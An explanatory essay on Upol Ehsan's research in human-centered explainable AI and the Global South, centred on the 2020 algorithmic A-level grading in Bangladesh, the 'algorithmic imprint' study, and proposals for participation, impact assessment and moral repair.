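# Upol Ehsan on the Global South in Explainable and Responsible AI

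## Who explanations are for: the origins of Ehsan's argument, to 2021

Upol Ehsan is a computer scientist from Dhaka, Bangladesh, who works on explainable and responsible AI. With Mark Riedl, his doctoral adviser at the Georgia Institute of Technology, he named and helped found human-centered explainable AI, an approach that starts from the people who need an explanation of an AI system. He also argues that researchers have organized the work of explaining and governing AI around users and institutions in the Global North, loosely the wealthy countries where most widely used AI systems originate. People in the Global South, the lower-income and formerly colonized countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, are affected by many of the same systems, but he says the field has largely overlooked them.

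Ehsan earned degrees in philosophy and physics-engineering at Washington and Lee University in Virginia, then spent about four years working as a management consultant and running a startup before he began his doctorate around 2015. While at Georgia Tech, he became an affiliate of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. He then became a 2024–25 fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Researcher Named to Harvard's Berkman-Klein Center Fellowship Program* (2024). He is now an assistant professor at Northeastern University in Boston, where his Khoury College profile, *Upol Ehsan*, lists computing in the Global South among his research interests, along with explainable AI and AI in health care.

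At Northeastern he is also his college's faculty lead for responsible AI governance and policy. Responsible AI is research and practice that aims to make AI systems fair, accountable and safe for the people they affect. Ehsan told Posner, in *Inside the project to make AI explainable for all*, that responsible AI depends on accountability, which depends on explainability, because people can't challenge a decision if nobody can tell them why the system made it.

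### Explainable AI, and explainable to whom

Many AI systems are neural networks, which use a huge number of learned numerical weights to turn an input into an output. Nobody can find the reason for an output by reading the weights, so engineers call such a system a black box. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research and methods meant to help people understand why an AI system produced a given output. A radiologist might want to know why software flagged a scan, or a loan officer might want to know why a system turned down an applicant.

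Some XAI methods rely on a model simple enough to inspect, such as a decision tree, though reading one still takes training. Others are post hoc, meaning they generate an explanation after the decision, perhaps a sentence or a picture. A post hoc explanation may be useful without describing exactly how the model works. In the 1980s, researchers worked on explaining rule-based systems. The field revived around 2017, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding work on it.

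Ehsan objected that the field had put nearly all its effort into opening the black box. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) asked "explainable to whom?", a question they thought the field had left implicit. Their example is a self-driving car. An engineer who wants to fix the braking and a passenger who wants to know whether the car detected the cyclist may both ask why it stopped, but one answer is unlikely to serve both. Human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI) therefore studies who needs an explanation and why, as well as how the model works. In The Gradient's *Upol Ehsan Interview*, a podcast recorded in November 2021, Ehsan said research on opening the box was worth doing, but the person opening it deserved just as much attention.

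The evidence in the 2020 paper came from work on the video game *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. Ehsan, Riedl and their coauthors had trained a neural network to give plain-English reasons for an AI agent's moves in the game. For the second version, they collected more than 2,000 explanations from 60 online workers who talked through their own play. Other participants then watched videos of the agent giving its reasons, and tended to prefer the more detailed ones, depending on the context. There were also hints in their comments that people familiar with computing differed from everyone else in how well they understood the agent and how much confidence they had in it. Ehsan and Riedl thought this was worth following up. A later study compared people with and without a background in AI, and Ehsan reported on the podcast that both groups put unwarranted faith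 in numerical explanations, even when they did not understand the numbers.

Ehsan's consulting work pointed to a different problem. A company had an accurate system that advised security analysts on which openings in its network to close and gave technical explanations, but fewer than 2% of the workforce used it. In *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, an essay in The Gradient, Ehsan wrote that the analysts ignored the system because they would be blamed for a bad decision and the machine would not.

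In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues named the remedy social transparency, which means showing people, next to an AI system's advice, who did what with similar advice in the past, when and why. They explored the concept in interviews with 29 AI users and practitioners, using a fictional tool that recommended prices to salespeople. A salesperson might learn that a director had rejected the recommended price for the same customer during the pandemic and offered a discount to keep the account. Ehsan said on the podcast that use of the security system rose to 96% after the company adopted social transparency. This is a consultant's before-and-after figure for one client, so it shows that the approach can work but gives little indication of how often it would.

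### Bangladesh, and technology from elsewhere

So far, Ehsan had studied only differences in people's professions and workplaces. The extended examples in the 2020 paper are a company buying cloud computing and a team of radiologists in an American hospital, and the nearest it comes to geography is a remark that critical reflection can help researchers "decolonize our thinking". But his interest in place predated that paper.

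He told the podcast's host, Andrey Kurenkov, that he came from Bangladesh and that the Global South was still a core part of his existence. His doctoral work had begun with wearable displays to help autistic children read social signals. He then turned to how such technologies work in the Global South, "where the technology is not necessarily made in". He first heard the term explainable AI after that, when Riedl mentioned a project that nobody had taken on.

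Near the end of the interview, he described work with Data & Society on a British exam-grading algorithm and said the press had ignored its effects abroad. This led him to say that if nobody amplifies the voices of people who are not at the table, "they often end up on the menu", a line that now opens most of his biographies. He also said he had mentored around 100 young people from many countries in Asia and Africa since about 2011.

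These passages take up a few minutes of a conversation that lasts over an hour and a half. The rest is about *Frogger*, office workers and the software they use. It seems that in 2021 Ehsan had a theory of explanation and a concern about the Global South, but had only started to connect them. That spring, the call for papers for his first HCXAI workshop, EasyChair's *HCXAI2021*, connected them in an open question about what putting XAI into practice in the Global South might entail.

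### The argument in steps

Ehsan's work up to 2021 contains the parts of an argument that runs from the nature of explanation to the neglect of the Global South, though no single work sets it out in full. The parts fit together roughly as follows.

1. An explanation succeeds only for a particular recipient. Ehsan states this outright. Ehsan and colleagues wrote in *Expanding Explainability* that an explanation explains nothing unless its recipient can take it in. They treated explaining as a transfer of knowledge from one party to another, which has to start from what the listener already believes or doesn't know.

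2. Recipients differ in training, institutions and culture. He states this too, but the support is uneven. The *Frogger* comments bear on training and the security company on institutions. For culture there is mostly assertion: Ehsan, Mara and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, the proposal for the 2021 workshop, describe real AI systems as culturally embedded and expect reactions to explanations to vary with people's social and educational profiles.

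3. Designers tend to build for people like themselves. This is partly a reconstruction. What Ehsan states is that XAI researchers often follow their own intuition about a good explanation instead of finding out what their audience needs. The criticism goes back to Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, who wanted the field to draw on philosophy and psychology and was not writing about nationality. Designers who trust their intuitions will presumably do best by people who share them. Ehsan comes close to saying so in the essay for The Gradient, where he warns that homogeneous teams cannot do meaningful human-centered work and asks for demographic diversity.

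4. Most designers, and most of the users whom researchers study, are in the Global North. Ehsan takes this as background. His profile at the institute, Data & Society's *Upol Ehsan*, refers to algorithms "made in the Global North" that others deploy in the Global South, and he made the same point in passing on the podcast. He offered no count in either place.

5. Explanations and safeguards will therefore fit people elsewhere badly. As a conclusion this is a reconstruction for the period up to 2021, when the workshop call was still asking where XAI in the Global South would match existing work and where it would depart from it. A year later Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Imprint*, their study of the exam algorithm, came nearer to stating it. They wrote that designers often assume the data and logistical support available where they themselves work.

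The argument is weakest where it moves from differences in profession to differences in place. The engineer and the passenger in the self-driving car may well live in the same city. A radiologist in Dhaka and one in Atlanta might want much the same explanation of a flagged scan, and each may have more in common with the other than with their own patients. Differences between recipients therefore do not by themselves make the Global South a special case. Something about the place has to change what an explanation must do, or whether anyone can act on it.

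The security company is a more relevant example here than the car, because the analysts' trouble came from how their employer assigned blame, and such arrangements vary between countries. An explanation of a rejected loan, for instance, is less useful to an applicant who has nowhere to appeal. Researchers would have to measure how large such effects are and whether they outweigh differences in training, which the work on *Frogger* and social transparency did not attempt.

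The case is easier to make for safeguards than for explanations. VentureBeat's *Building AI for the Global South* reported on a paper by other researchers, who argued that fairness frameworks developed in the West may not transfer directly to India, where algorithms can harm Muslims or people oppressed by the caste system. An auditor whose framework covers only race and sex can pass a system that disadvantages people by caste.

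### Who is studied, who designs, who is harmed

Ehsan's line about the table and the menu makes three claims about the people whose voices need amplifying: researchers and reporters have not studied them, they do not help design systems or decide on their use, and the systems harm them. All three claims may be true of the same people, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research on algorithmic fairness as still heavily concentrated in Western contexts. The remark appears in the paper's introduction, though it is a common one.

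*15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review of the fairness literature, sorted papers by the country of the first author's institution. Only about 5% came from the Global South in the earlier years, with a marked rise in 2023. The reviewers caution that their databases may miss regional publications. A bigger problem for Ehsan's purposes is that people who write papers about fairness are mostly not the people who build lending or grading software, so the figure is an indirect guide to who designs such software.

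Harm is the hardest of the three to establish. Ehsan and colleagues say in *The Algorithmic Imprint* that algorithms from the Global North disproportionately affect people in the Global South. That is a comparison, and a case study of one country is not enough to support it. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2024) write that the harms they identified may be prevalent in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, and also among marginalized communities in Europe and North America. They say the common factor is who has the power to raise the alarm and get redress, rather than geography.

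One of these claims can be true where another is false. A bank in Dhaka could hire local engineers to build a lending model that poor borrowers cannot contest, which would harm people in the Global South even though the designers also come from there. An American translation tool might work well in Bangladesh even if no researcher has studied it there. And a researcher who interviews a hundred Bangladeshi users fills a gap in the literature without giving any of them a say in the next design.

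The term Global South is itself contested. The UN's trade and development body uses it for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, most of Asia, and Oceania apart from Australia and New Zealand, which together include more than 70 countries and over half the world's population. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics about the term. Some defined it by region, some by income and some by colonial history. Many disliked it but felt pressure to use it because of how research and funding work. Radiya-Dixit and Christin object that it groups together countries with very different political power and technology, and suggests people who don't understand machines. "Majority World", a common alternative, at least refers to what these countries have, but it is no more specific.

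The label "Global South" also hides class differences. Radiya-Dixit and Christin cite earlier scholarship that treats Aadhaar, India's national identity database, as a governing elite exploiting its own population, and Chinese exports of surveillance technology as one Southern country exploiting another. In Bangladesh, some families pay for British school exams and others have children who work for a living, and an algorithm that wrongs the first group may never affect the second. Radiya-Dixit and Christin advise naming the region and community one means. Ehsan later interviewed people in Bangladesh about the exam algorithm, and by that standard "students and teachers in Bangladesh, most of them in Dhaka" describes his evidence better than "the Global South".

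## Algorithmic exam grading in Bangladesh: the 2020 events and the 2022 study

The exam-grading algorithm that Ehsan brought up on the podcast was used in the summer of 2020. The pandemic had stopped that year's A levels, the British school-leaving exams that many universities rely on for admissions. Exam boards instead asked teachers to estimate grades, then adjusted the estimates with a formula. Students protested the results, and the boards backed down within a week. According to Georgia Tech's *The Algorithm and the Damage Done*, Ehsan learned of the protests from a news report about Britain, but students take the same exams in more than 160 countries, including his own, Bangladesh.

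*The Algorithmic Imprint*, which Ehsan wrote with Riedl and with Ranjit Singh and Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, describes the same months in Bangladesh. Ehsan and his colleagues said they chose Bangladesh because the press had paid little attention to students outside the UK, and because a country whose schools don't match the designers' assumptions might reveal problems that are hard to see elsewhere.

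Newspapers in other countries did cover the protests there, although Ehsan told Georgia Tech that these "were never covered", so the first reason needs qualifying. Dawn's *Students protest CAIE's 'discriminatory' downgrading of O, A level results* (2020) described hundreds of students and parents marching in Islamabad, and Nepal Monitor (2020) carried a report of 50 to 60 students outside the British Council in Kathmandu. Two Bangladeshi papers, The Daily Star and The Business Standard, wrote about students in Dhaka. Ehsan and colleagues have a better claim to having written the first connected account of the events in Bangladesh.

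### The interviews

From July 2021 the researchers interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, for about an hour at a time. They spoke to 44 of the 47 twice, near the start and end of the project. They had also held 103 informal conversations since September 2020, the early ones partly to win the trust of people who feared retribution for talking. Most participants lived in Dhaka, and most of the interviews were in Bangla. Two researchers then coded the material and grouped the codes into themes, a method called thematic analysis.

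The students had entered for exams with one of two British boards, Cambridge International or Pearson Edexcel. The paper lists 19 Cambridge candidates and 8 Edexcel candidates but does not account for the other six of the 33 students. Its timeline follows Cambridge's because Edexcel's dates were roughly the same and teachers thought Cambridge gave better updates.

The candidates' families are not typical of Bangladesh. Participants reported paying about $574 to register for a single subject, or around $2,300 for four. One student said that most candidates were lower middle class or wealthier, and that some families saved for years or took out a loan.

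### From cancellation to reversal

Bangladesh went into lockdown around March 15. According to the participants, Cambridge cancelled its exams in the UK on March 20 but not abroad, and one student concluded that the board cared only about the safety of British students. Three days later, the board cancelled the exams everywhere.

On April 8, Cambridge International (2020) set out what would replace the exams. Teachers would estimate a grade for each student in each subject, which the board called a predicted grade and Ehsan and colleagues call a teacher assessed grade. Teachers would also rank the students, with no ties. Schools had to submit the grades and rankings by June 16. Cambridge would then standardize the grades by adjusting them in light of the school's past results.

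This process relied on evidence of each student's earlier work, and many schools in Bangladesh had little of it. Participants said students there tend to take schoolwork lightly and do most of their studying in the last 30 to 60 days before an exam. Only the exam had ever counted, so few schools had kept careful records. Schools improvised, and some told students to work through the past five to ten years of exam papers at home. For a student taking five subjects, that meant 25 to 50 years' worth of papers. Many students copied from the published answer keys, and one said this was fair in the circumstances. The boards did not pay teachers for the extra work.

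Teachers in Bangladesh tend to mark mock exams harshly to make students work harder. Many expected the boards' system to adjust for this by raising the grades. One said afterwards that the algorithm was clearly stupid. But Cambridge International had asked for the grade each student would most likely have achieved in the real exam, so teachers who submitted harsh mock marks were not following the instructions. The principal of a Dhaka school told The Business Standard (*Cambridge International to re-grade A-Level results soon*) that many schools had misunderstood the instructions.

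Grades in Bangladesh improved when the boards went back to the teachers' figures, so those figures were mostly higher than the standardized ones. Harsh marking by teachers may have hurt some students, but it can't be the main reason the results were so disappointing.

Teachers prepared the grades without knowing how the standardization would work, and students did not know either. On May 14, Cambridge International told schools that it would give details only after the submission window closed. One teacher suspected that the boards were waiting until everyone was too tired to object. Cambridge may also have wanted to keep schools from tailoring their grades to the formula, though it gave no reason at the time.

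Ehsan and colleagues date the first explanation to around July 31. In mid-June Cambridge International had promised more detail for the following week, so some schools may have heard something earlier. Cambridge International did not publish the formula until August 11, along with the results.

That day Cambridge International issued more than 950,000 grades in 139 countries. Just over half matched the teachers' predictions, and most of the rest were lower. The Business Standard reported that over 8,000 students in Bangladesh received Cambridge results. The secretary general of the country's association of English-medium schools told the paper that students had become victims of their alumni, because his school's past results had pulled down the grades of candidates capable of an A*. In *The Disaster of A Result*, an article in The Daily Star, Shikha quoted a student whose economics grade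 had fallen from an A to an E and who could no longer apply to most universities in the country.

Students in Bangladesh also protested, and Ehsan and colleagues say they risked arrest by doing so. Many blamed their teachers, the only people they could reach. One teacher with more than 20 years' experience had 83 missed calls in two hours.

Pranab Kumar Panday, a professor of public administration, complained in *Cambridge's mockery with students' future* (The Business Standard) that only schools, not individual students, could ask for a review. He knew a student in the city of Rajshahi whose school had predicted three A*s and an A, but who received an A, two Bs and a C.

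On August 17, Cambridge International announced that no grade would be lower than the school's prediction. Pearson announced the same change to its international A levels in *Update following government announcement* (2020), after the British government had backed down over grades in England. Cambridge attributed its decision to feedback from schools and students. It is unclear how much the protests in Dhaka influenced either decision.

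### Whose algorithm it was

Ehsan and colleagues refer to "the Ofqual algorithm", after the regulator that oversees exams in England. The name isn't quite right for the Cambridge candidates, who were most of the students in the study whose exam board is known. On results day, Cambridge International called its process "similar to the process used in the UK". It wrote in *Explaining our statistical standardisation process in more detail* that its method had similarities with those of other boards but differed from them.

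In Cambridge's version, the board looked at how many of a school's students had achieved each grade or better in June 2017, 2018 and 2019, giving most weight to the largest and most recent sets of results. It combined this with the worldwide results for 2019 to get an expected proportion, and multiplied that by the number of students in 2020. It rounded the result towards the teachers' predictions, so 3.8 students at A* became 4 if the teachers had predicted six A*s and 3 if they had predicted two. The board then gave the A*s to the top students in the ranking, the As to the next ones, and so on.

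The method in England also combined three years of school results with a ranking. But Ofqual had exam boards compare the earlier attainment of the 2020 students with that of previous years, so that a stronger group could get better grades. Cambridge did not list earlier attainment among its inputs, and in June it told schools not to send information about unusual cohorts because it could not use such information.

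The methods also differed in how they treated small schools. Kolkman, who studies algorithmic decisions in the public sector, notes that the English method relied more on teachers' grades when a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject. Cambridge relied more on worldwide results when a school had few past results, and a school new to the subject got the worldwide proportions. A strong group at a new school in Dhaka would therefore have been better off under the English rules, but a weak group would have gained from Cambridge's rule, which was not specific to poorer countries. One teacher in the study feared that regional or global averages would be disastrous for students in Bangladesh, but Ehsan and colleagues do not make the comparison with England.

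The difference also makes it harder to interpret the finding that only 2 of the 47 participants recognized the standardization equation when it came up in their interviews. Ehsan and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor disclosure, which it may well be, but they don't say whose equation it was. If it was Ofqual's, most of the students had never had reason to see it.

The boards had a reason to standardize grades. Cambridge found that teachers' predictions alone would have made about 20% of its international A level grades A*s, compared with about 10% in the previous three years, according to Tes, a British education magazine. Students who earned an A* in 2019 might reasonably have objected to that increase.

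### What remained after the reversal

The study's central idea is that withdrawing an algorithm doesn't necessarily undo its effects. Ehsan and colleagues call the effects that remain on data, institutions and people the algorithmic imprint, and the period after the algorithm's withdrawal its afterlife. They compare the imprint to a palimpsest, a page that still shows traces of earlier writing.

The 2022 study's main evidence is how teachers arrived at their grades. Standardization required a ranking without ties, so teachers had to rank students they considered equal. Every teacher said they would have graded differently without this requirement. On August 17 the boards went back to the grades teachers had submitted in June, and nobody graded the students again from scratch. One teacher said that "the ghost of the algorithm is still there".

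In a hypothetical class of ten, Nadia and Rafi are equally good at physics, and their teacher would give both an A. Because she can't submit a tie, she ranks Nadia fourth and Rafi fifth. She also sets the A/B boundary between them, so Nadia gets an A and Rafi a B. Cambridge's formula then allows the class three grades of A or better and four of B or better, so Nadia falls to a B and Rafi to a C. The reversal gives them back the A and the B, but Rafi's grade is still one below Nadia's, although they are equally good.

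| | If the teacher splits their grades | If the teacher gives both an A |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own view | Nadia A, Rafi A | Nadia A, Rafi A |
| Submitted in June | Nadia A, Rafi B | Nadia A, Rafi A |
| August 11 | Nadia B, Rafi C | Nadia B, Rafi C |
| After August 17 | Nadia A, Rafi B | Nadia A, Rafi A |

The right-hand column matters because the boards did not require the teacher to give Nadia and Rafi different grades. They told schools to rank students within each grade. In a factsheet for American schools, Cambridge International gave the example of a school ranking 15 students predicted a B from 1 to 15. Pearson's *Guide to grades and ranking* (2020) contains the same instruction. A teacher could have given both students an A and ranked Nadia just above Rafi, and the reversal would then have made them equal again.

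The ranking could therefore affect the final grades only if it changed how teachers graded. All 14 teachers said it did, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. They may have ranked the whole class first and then divided it into grades, or misread the instructions. But Ehsan and colleagues do not report how many grades changed or by how much, and they rely on what teachers remembered a year or more later. The researchers also asked a somewhat leading question when they asked whether teachers would have graded differently if they had not had to rank students "as the algorithm required".

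The final grades contain a more direct trace of the algorithm, which the paper overlooks. Ehsan and colleagues describe the revised grades as based on the teachers' assessments alone. But under Cambridge's announcement of August 17, students kept the algorithm's standardized grade if it was higher than their teacher's prediction, and Pearson had the same rule. Few people would complain about this imprint, because these students benefited from it.

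The same rule meant that no student's grade could fall in the revision, so the fact that all 33 students' grades rose or stayed the same is little evidence of how well the revision worked. The rule also didn't protect students whose teachers had marked them harshly in the hope that the system would raise their grades. If the school's past results were too weak for that to happen, the student was left with the harsh grade.

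Ehsan and colleagues find imprints at three levels. The infrastructural imprint is in the data and the routines for producing it: the rankings, the hurried mock exams, and the grades that still depended on both.

The social imprint is on relationships, especially those between students and teachers. One teacher said the boards had used them as "human shields". The paper suggests that an algorithm's need for ranked data can permanently damage such relationships. However, its interviews suggest the damage was less lasting, since many students apologized after the revision. The teacher with the 83 missed calls received flowers and was by then angry only with the boards.

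The individual imprint is psychological. Students spoke of a "bad aftertaste" even when their grades had improved, and the same teacher had doubted their own worth for the first time in a long career. Ehsan's interest began with this effect. He told Georgia Tech he had wondered why people were still angry when their results weren't bad. The account of how these people felt is well supported, but it is harder to say whether the algorithm caused those feelings, because the lockdown, the cancelled exams and the week of bad results would all have been upsetting too.

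### Fairness from the participants' side

Several participants saw the episode as colonial. One student said registering for the exams felt like "paying money to my colonizer" for proof of being no dumber than a British student. The student added that their parents might have chosen a Bangladeshi curriculum if universities around the world had accepted it. A teacher said schools in Bangladesh had to do "what the colonial masters ask". Everyone the researchers asked said the boards had not consulted them about the new assessment. Cambridge said it had worked with education authorities, governments and schools around the world, which could be true even if it had not consulted these participants.

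Some of this grievance is specific to Bangladesh's position, since students there depend on a foreign certificate and, for three days in March, had less protection than candidates in the UK. Students in England shared other parts of it. They also found that a formula had marked them down because of their school's past results, and they marched on the Department for Education in protest.

Ehsan and colleagues treat such testimony as evidence about fairness. They propose situated fairness, which means judging an algorithm by the accounts of the people who live with it as well as by statistical measures. The idea draws on Donna Haraway, a feminist scholar of science, who argued that everyone observes a technology from a particular position and that researchers should be answerable for theirs.

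The Bangladesh case supports this fairly well. An auditor who looked only at the final grades would have found that no student had done worse than their teacher predicted, but would have missed the unpaid work, the copied mock exams and the students who turned on their teachers. Many participants shared emails that backed up their accounts of the sequence of events, and Cambridge's own updates confirm several details, including the March 23 cancellation, the June 16 deadline and the spreadsheet for submitting ranks.

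But people can be wrong about how a system works, as the teachers were when they expected it to allow for their harsh marking. They also disagree. One student in the study called the exam "the great equalizer". The Daily Star's *No assessed grades for upcoming O/A level exams* reports that, before that year's October–November session, other students in Bangladesh demonstrated for predicted grades and against sitting exams in the pandemic. An account of fairness based on testimony needs a way to decide between conflicting views, and the paper doesn't offer one.

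The second round of interviews is weaker evidence than the first because sympathetic interviewers explained the idea of the imprint to participants before asking them to reflect on it. Participants evidently found the idea useful, and one student said it helped them see that the boards were to blame, not the teachers. Ehsan and colleagues also say that participants often spoke of the algorithm's "ghost" and that this shaped the concept, so the idea did not come only from the researchers.

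Ehsan and colleagues interviewed nobody in the UK, so they could not test their claim that algorithms from the Global North disproportionately affect the Global South. The published figures don't settle it either. Kolkman writes that almost 40% of students in England and Wales received lower grades than they had anticipated. Cambridge's statement implies that it lowered between a quarter and a half of its grades worldwide, but gives no separate figure for Bangladesh. Cambridge received a prediction for every grade it standardized, so it could work out whether students in Bangladesh had their grades lowered more than students elsewhere. That comparison would leave out the extra work and the missing records, on which much of the argument for disproportionate harm rests.

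## What Ehsan proposes: design, governance and repair, 2022 to 2026

Ehsan's remedies start from the idea that an algorithm affects people before anyone runs it and after its owner withdraws it. Ehsan and colleagues proposed most of them at the end of *The Algorithmic Imprint*, as a starting point for discussion, and Ehsan added reparations in an interview. They did not test any of the remedies. The exam case at least allows a check, in hindsight, of whether the remedies would have caught the ranking without ties, or the school records that didn't exist, in time to act.

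Cambridge had only about two weeks between cancelling its exams worldwide and announcing their replacement, and then ten more weeks before the schools' deadline in which it could have changed the instructions.

### Before schools submitted their grades

One remedy, which came from the participants, is to ask whether the task needs an algorithm at all. A student pointed out that the boards had ended up issuing grades without the algorithm and asked, "So why did we add it in the first place". Whoever commissions a system has to answer that question, so in this case the boards had to answer it in March. If they had decided against standardization, they would have had no use for the ranking. They would still have needed teachers to estimate grades, so the missing records would have caused the same trouble. They might also reasonably have decided that they did need the algorithm, since teachers'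 predictions alone would have roughly doubled the usual share of A*s.

Ehsan and colleagues also want developers to add checkpoints at which they consider what a system might leave behind. At such a checkpoint in early April, a reviewer at Cambridge could have asked what would remain if the board had to drop the formula in August. The teachers' grades would remain, so the board needed grades it could use without the formula. It could have collected them first and asked for the ranking a few weeks later. It could also have stressed that students with different ranks could have the same grade, which its instructions allowed but some teachers may have missed.

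The same reviewer would probably have missed the problem with records unless someone had asked how schools in Dhaka kept them, because staff in Cambridge may not have known. Ehsan and colleagues recommend that design teams work with the people a system will affect, and name several established methods. In scenario-based design, a team writes short stories about people using a planned system and works through them to see what could go wrong. In value-sensitive design, the team identifies everyone the system touches, finds out what matters to them, and treats that as a requirement alongside speed or accuracy.

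If Cambridge had shown a teacher in Dhaka a story about estimating grades from classwork, the teacher might have asked in April whether schools were supposed to make the data "out of thin air", as one teacher asked the researchers more than a year later. Cambridge could then have set one short piece of work for every school to mark. Even that would have been hard in Bangladesh, where another teacher said online learning barely existed and internet data was expensive.

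Training is the other preventive measure. Developers would practise imagining what could go wrong, and users would learn that an algorithm's effects can outlast it. But in 2020 teachers needed an explanation of the formula before the deadline, which would have warned them not to expect it to raise harsh marks. A general course on algorithms would not have been a substitute for that explanation.

### After the algorithm is withdrawn

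In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organization reviews a system's likely effects, usually before using it. Ehsan and colleagues want regulators to extend the assessment to cover the work people must do to produce the data and the period after the system is withdrawn. They include data work because existing safeguards concentrate on the tasks closest to data scientists. For the period after withdrawal, they give the example of Facebook, which stopped using its facial recognition algorithm but, they say, kept models trained on the data and continued to use the algorithm on other platforms it owned.

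For the exams, a regulator could have required the boards to ask a sample of schools in each country what records they held. This remedy seems the most likely to have revealed that records were missing, since it doesn't rely on a designer thinking to ask about Bangladesh. However, the regulator would have had to insist on it in the first weeks of a pandemic.

An assessment after August 17 would have found that the ranking had affected grades, because every teacher in the study said so. But correcting the grades at that point would have been much harder than keeping the ranking from influencing them in April. By August, teachers had seen the results, and some had taken calls from angry students. If the boards had invited new grades, teachers would have had good reason to raise them whether or not the ranking had lowered them.

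Georgia Tech reported Ehsan's view that when an algorithm harms a group of people, reparations should be considered. He did not say who should pay, how much or on what evidence. In the exam case, teachers have the simplest claim, for work the boards never paid for. Students whose teachers marked them harshly may have a claim too, but it would be hard to establish what grades they deserved because the exam never took place. Putting a figure on six days of distress would be harder still. All of these people would also be claiming against an organization in another country.

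### The comparison with colonialism

Ehsan told Georgia Tech that Bangladeshis still live with remnants of British infrastructure. "Just because colonizers leave, does not mean colonialism has left", he said, comparing the effects of colonialism to pencil marks that remain visible after being erased. He said an algorithm's impact likewise outlasts the algorithm.

The comparison is useful because it shows who controls the ending. The boards decided to introduce the formula and then to drop it, and students in Dhaka learned of both decisions afterwards. They still depended on the boards, since anyone who wanted to study abroad with A levels needed the same certificate.

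It is less clear whether Ehsan means that the algorithm resembled colonial rule or that it was part of what colonial rule left behind. If it only resembled colonial rule, the comparison also applies to students in England. If it was part of the legacy, the main remnant is the exam system, which would exist without the formula and which better algorithm design would not remove. Georgia Tech reports an argument connecting the two, that imprints can do more damage when they reinforce older systems of oppression. This is plausible, but to test it Ehsan would have to compare Bangladesh with a country where students take the same exams but which was never a British colony.

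The comparison is also historically strained, because colonial rule rested on force and lasted for generations, whereas the standardized grades stood for six days and families had paid to enter the exams. Ehsan and colleagues note that the British Council, which administers the exams in Bangladesh, had been there for 70 years in 2021, which means it arrived a few years after British rule ended in 1947.

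### Consulting people in 160 countries

Participation is the most labor-intensive of Ehsan's remedies. The Bangladesh study took 91 interviews over two rounds. The same effort in 160 countries would take more than 14,500 interviews, plus translation and analysis.

Ehsan took up this problem with Meg Young, a researcher at Data & Society, and five others. Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, describe three ways in which commercial AI and community participation pull apart:

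- Companies centralize development, while participatory projects distribute it among the people involved.
- Companies work with "calculable" publics, meaning people they can identify and count, while participatory projects let people decide for themselves that a system affects them. An exam board's list of candidates, for instance, leaves out the parents who paid the fees.
- Companies tend to value public input as a means to a better product, while the participatory tradition values it for its own sake and wants to shift power.

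Young and colleagues call these tensions "not irresolvable but contingent". Commercial AI spread because companies invested heavily in the infrastructure to move it between places, and Young and colleagues argue that participation could spread too with similar investment. They offer case studies of investments that supported participation. This answers the objection that participation cannot scale, but leaves open who would pay for it.

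World Wide Dishes is a modest, community-led project to collect data about food from different cultures. Building it from the bottom up still took "an immense amount of labour", according to *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025). The project relied on community members who used their standing as insiders to persuade others to take part.

There are ways to spend less. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, recommends starting with the people a system is most likely to harm, who can suggest specific changes even though they don't represent everyone. Consulting a cross-section of the public can reach thousands of people, but their answers are often abstract. In forums run by Meta and Stanford, for example, participants from around the world considered whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. *Participation in the age of foundation models* proposes a shared layer of rules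 and technical tools for a whole field, such as clinical care or journalism, so that communities don't have to start again with every new application. Schools in South Asia might similarly agree once on how to record classwork and use that arrangement with any exam board.

The exam boards were better placed than most technology companies, because they already had a British Council office and 146 registered schools in Bangladesh. A short questionnaire to a few schools in each country could have revealed the missing records, which would have been enough to avoid the worst mistakes. It would have been a poor substitute for a year of interviews on subjects like resentment or self-worth, and teachers who feared retribution for talking to researchers might have been even less frank with the boards.

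Keeping grades to the same standard everywhere is a harder problem than cost. Students in Dhaka pay for a British certificate because universities abroad treat it like one from a school in England. Local consultation could have changed how teachers in Bangladesh gathered evidence, but if it had led to an easier standard there, the certificate would have been worth less.

### Moral repair and AI debris

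Most of Ehsan's remedies are meant to prevent harm, which the philosophers Pak-Hang Wong and Gernot Rieder see as a gap. In *After Harm* (2025), they take the idea of the imprint and the exam case from Ehsan and colleagues, but object that the group's recommendations stay largely within the preventive approach of current AI policy. Their objection is fair to the 2022 study, though the interview about reparations goes further.

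Wong and Rieder argue that withdrawing a system, reversing its decisions and paying compensation may not repair the relationship between wrongdoers and the people they wronged. They borrow the term "moral repair" from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, who holds that nobody can undo a wrong, but people can still do right by the victim afterward. On this view, Ehsan does not contradict himself when he says that algorithms have no undo button and also calls for reparations.

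Wong and Rieder adapt Walker's six tasks to algorithms. Those responsible must accept responsibility, then acknowledge and address the harm. The parties, with help from the wider community, must then reaffirm the standards that the system violated, restore confidence that others will respect them, rebuild hope that they deserve trust, and reconnect the wrongdoers and the wronged as far as possible. After the exams, this would have meant public apologies to students and teachers, direct meetings with them, and assurances that nothing similar would happen again. One student told Ehsan and colleagues that the boards never explicitly acknowledged removing an algorithm, so by that account they had not completed even the first task. Students in Bangladesh did more for moral repair than the boards did, because they apologized to their teachers.

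The proposal is weaker on who carries out the repair when the wrongdoers refuse or can't be identified. In those cases, Wong and Rieder assign the task to the community. The exam boards are easy to identify, but it is harder to say which community a board in Cambridge shares with a teacher in Dhaka, or what power that community would have over the board. Wong and Rieder discuss Bangladesh only as the place where the case happened and don't consider whether repair between countries differs from repair within one.

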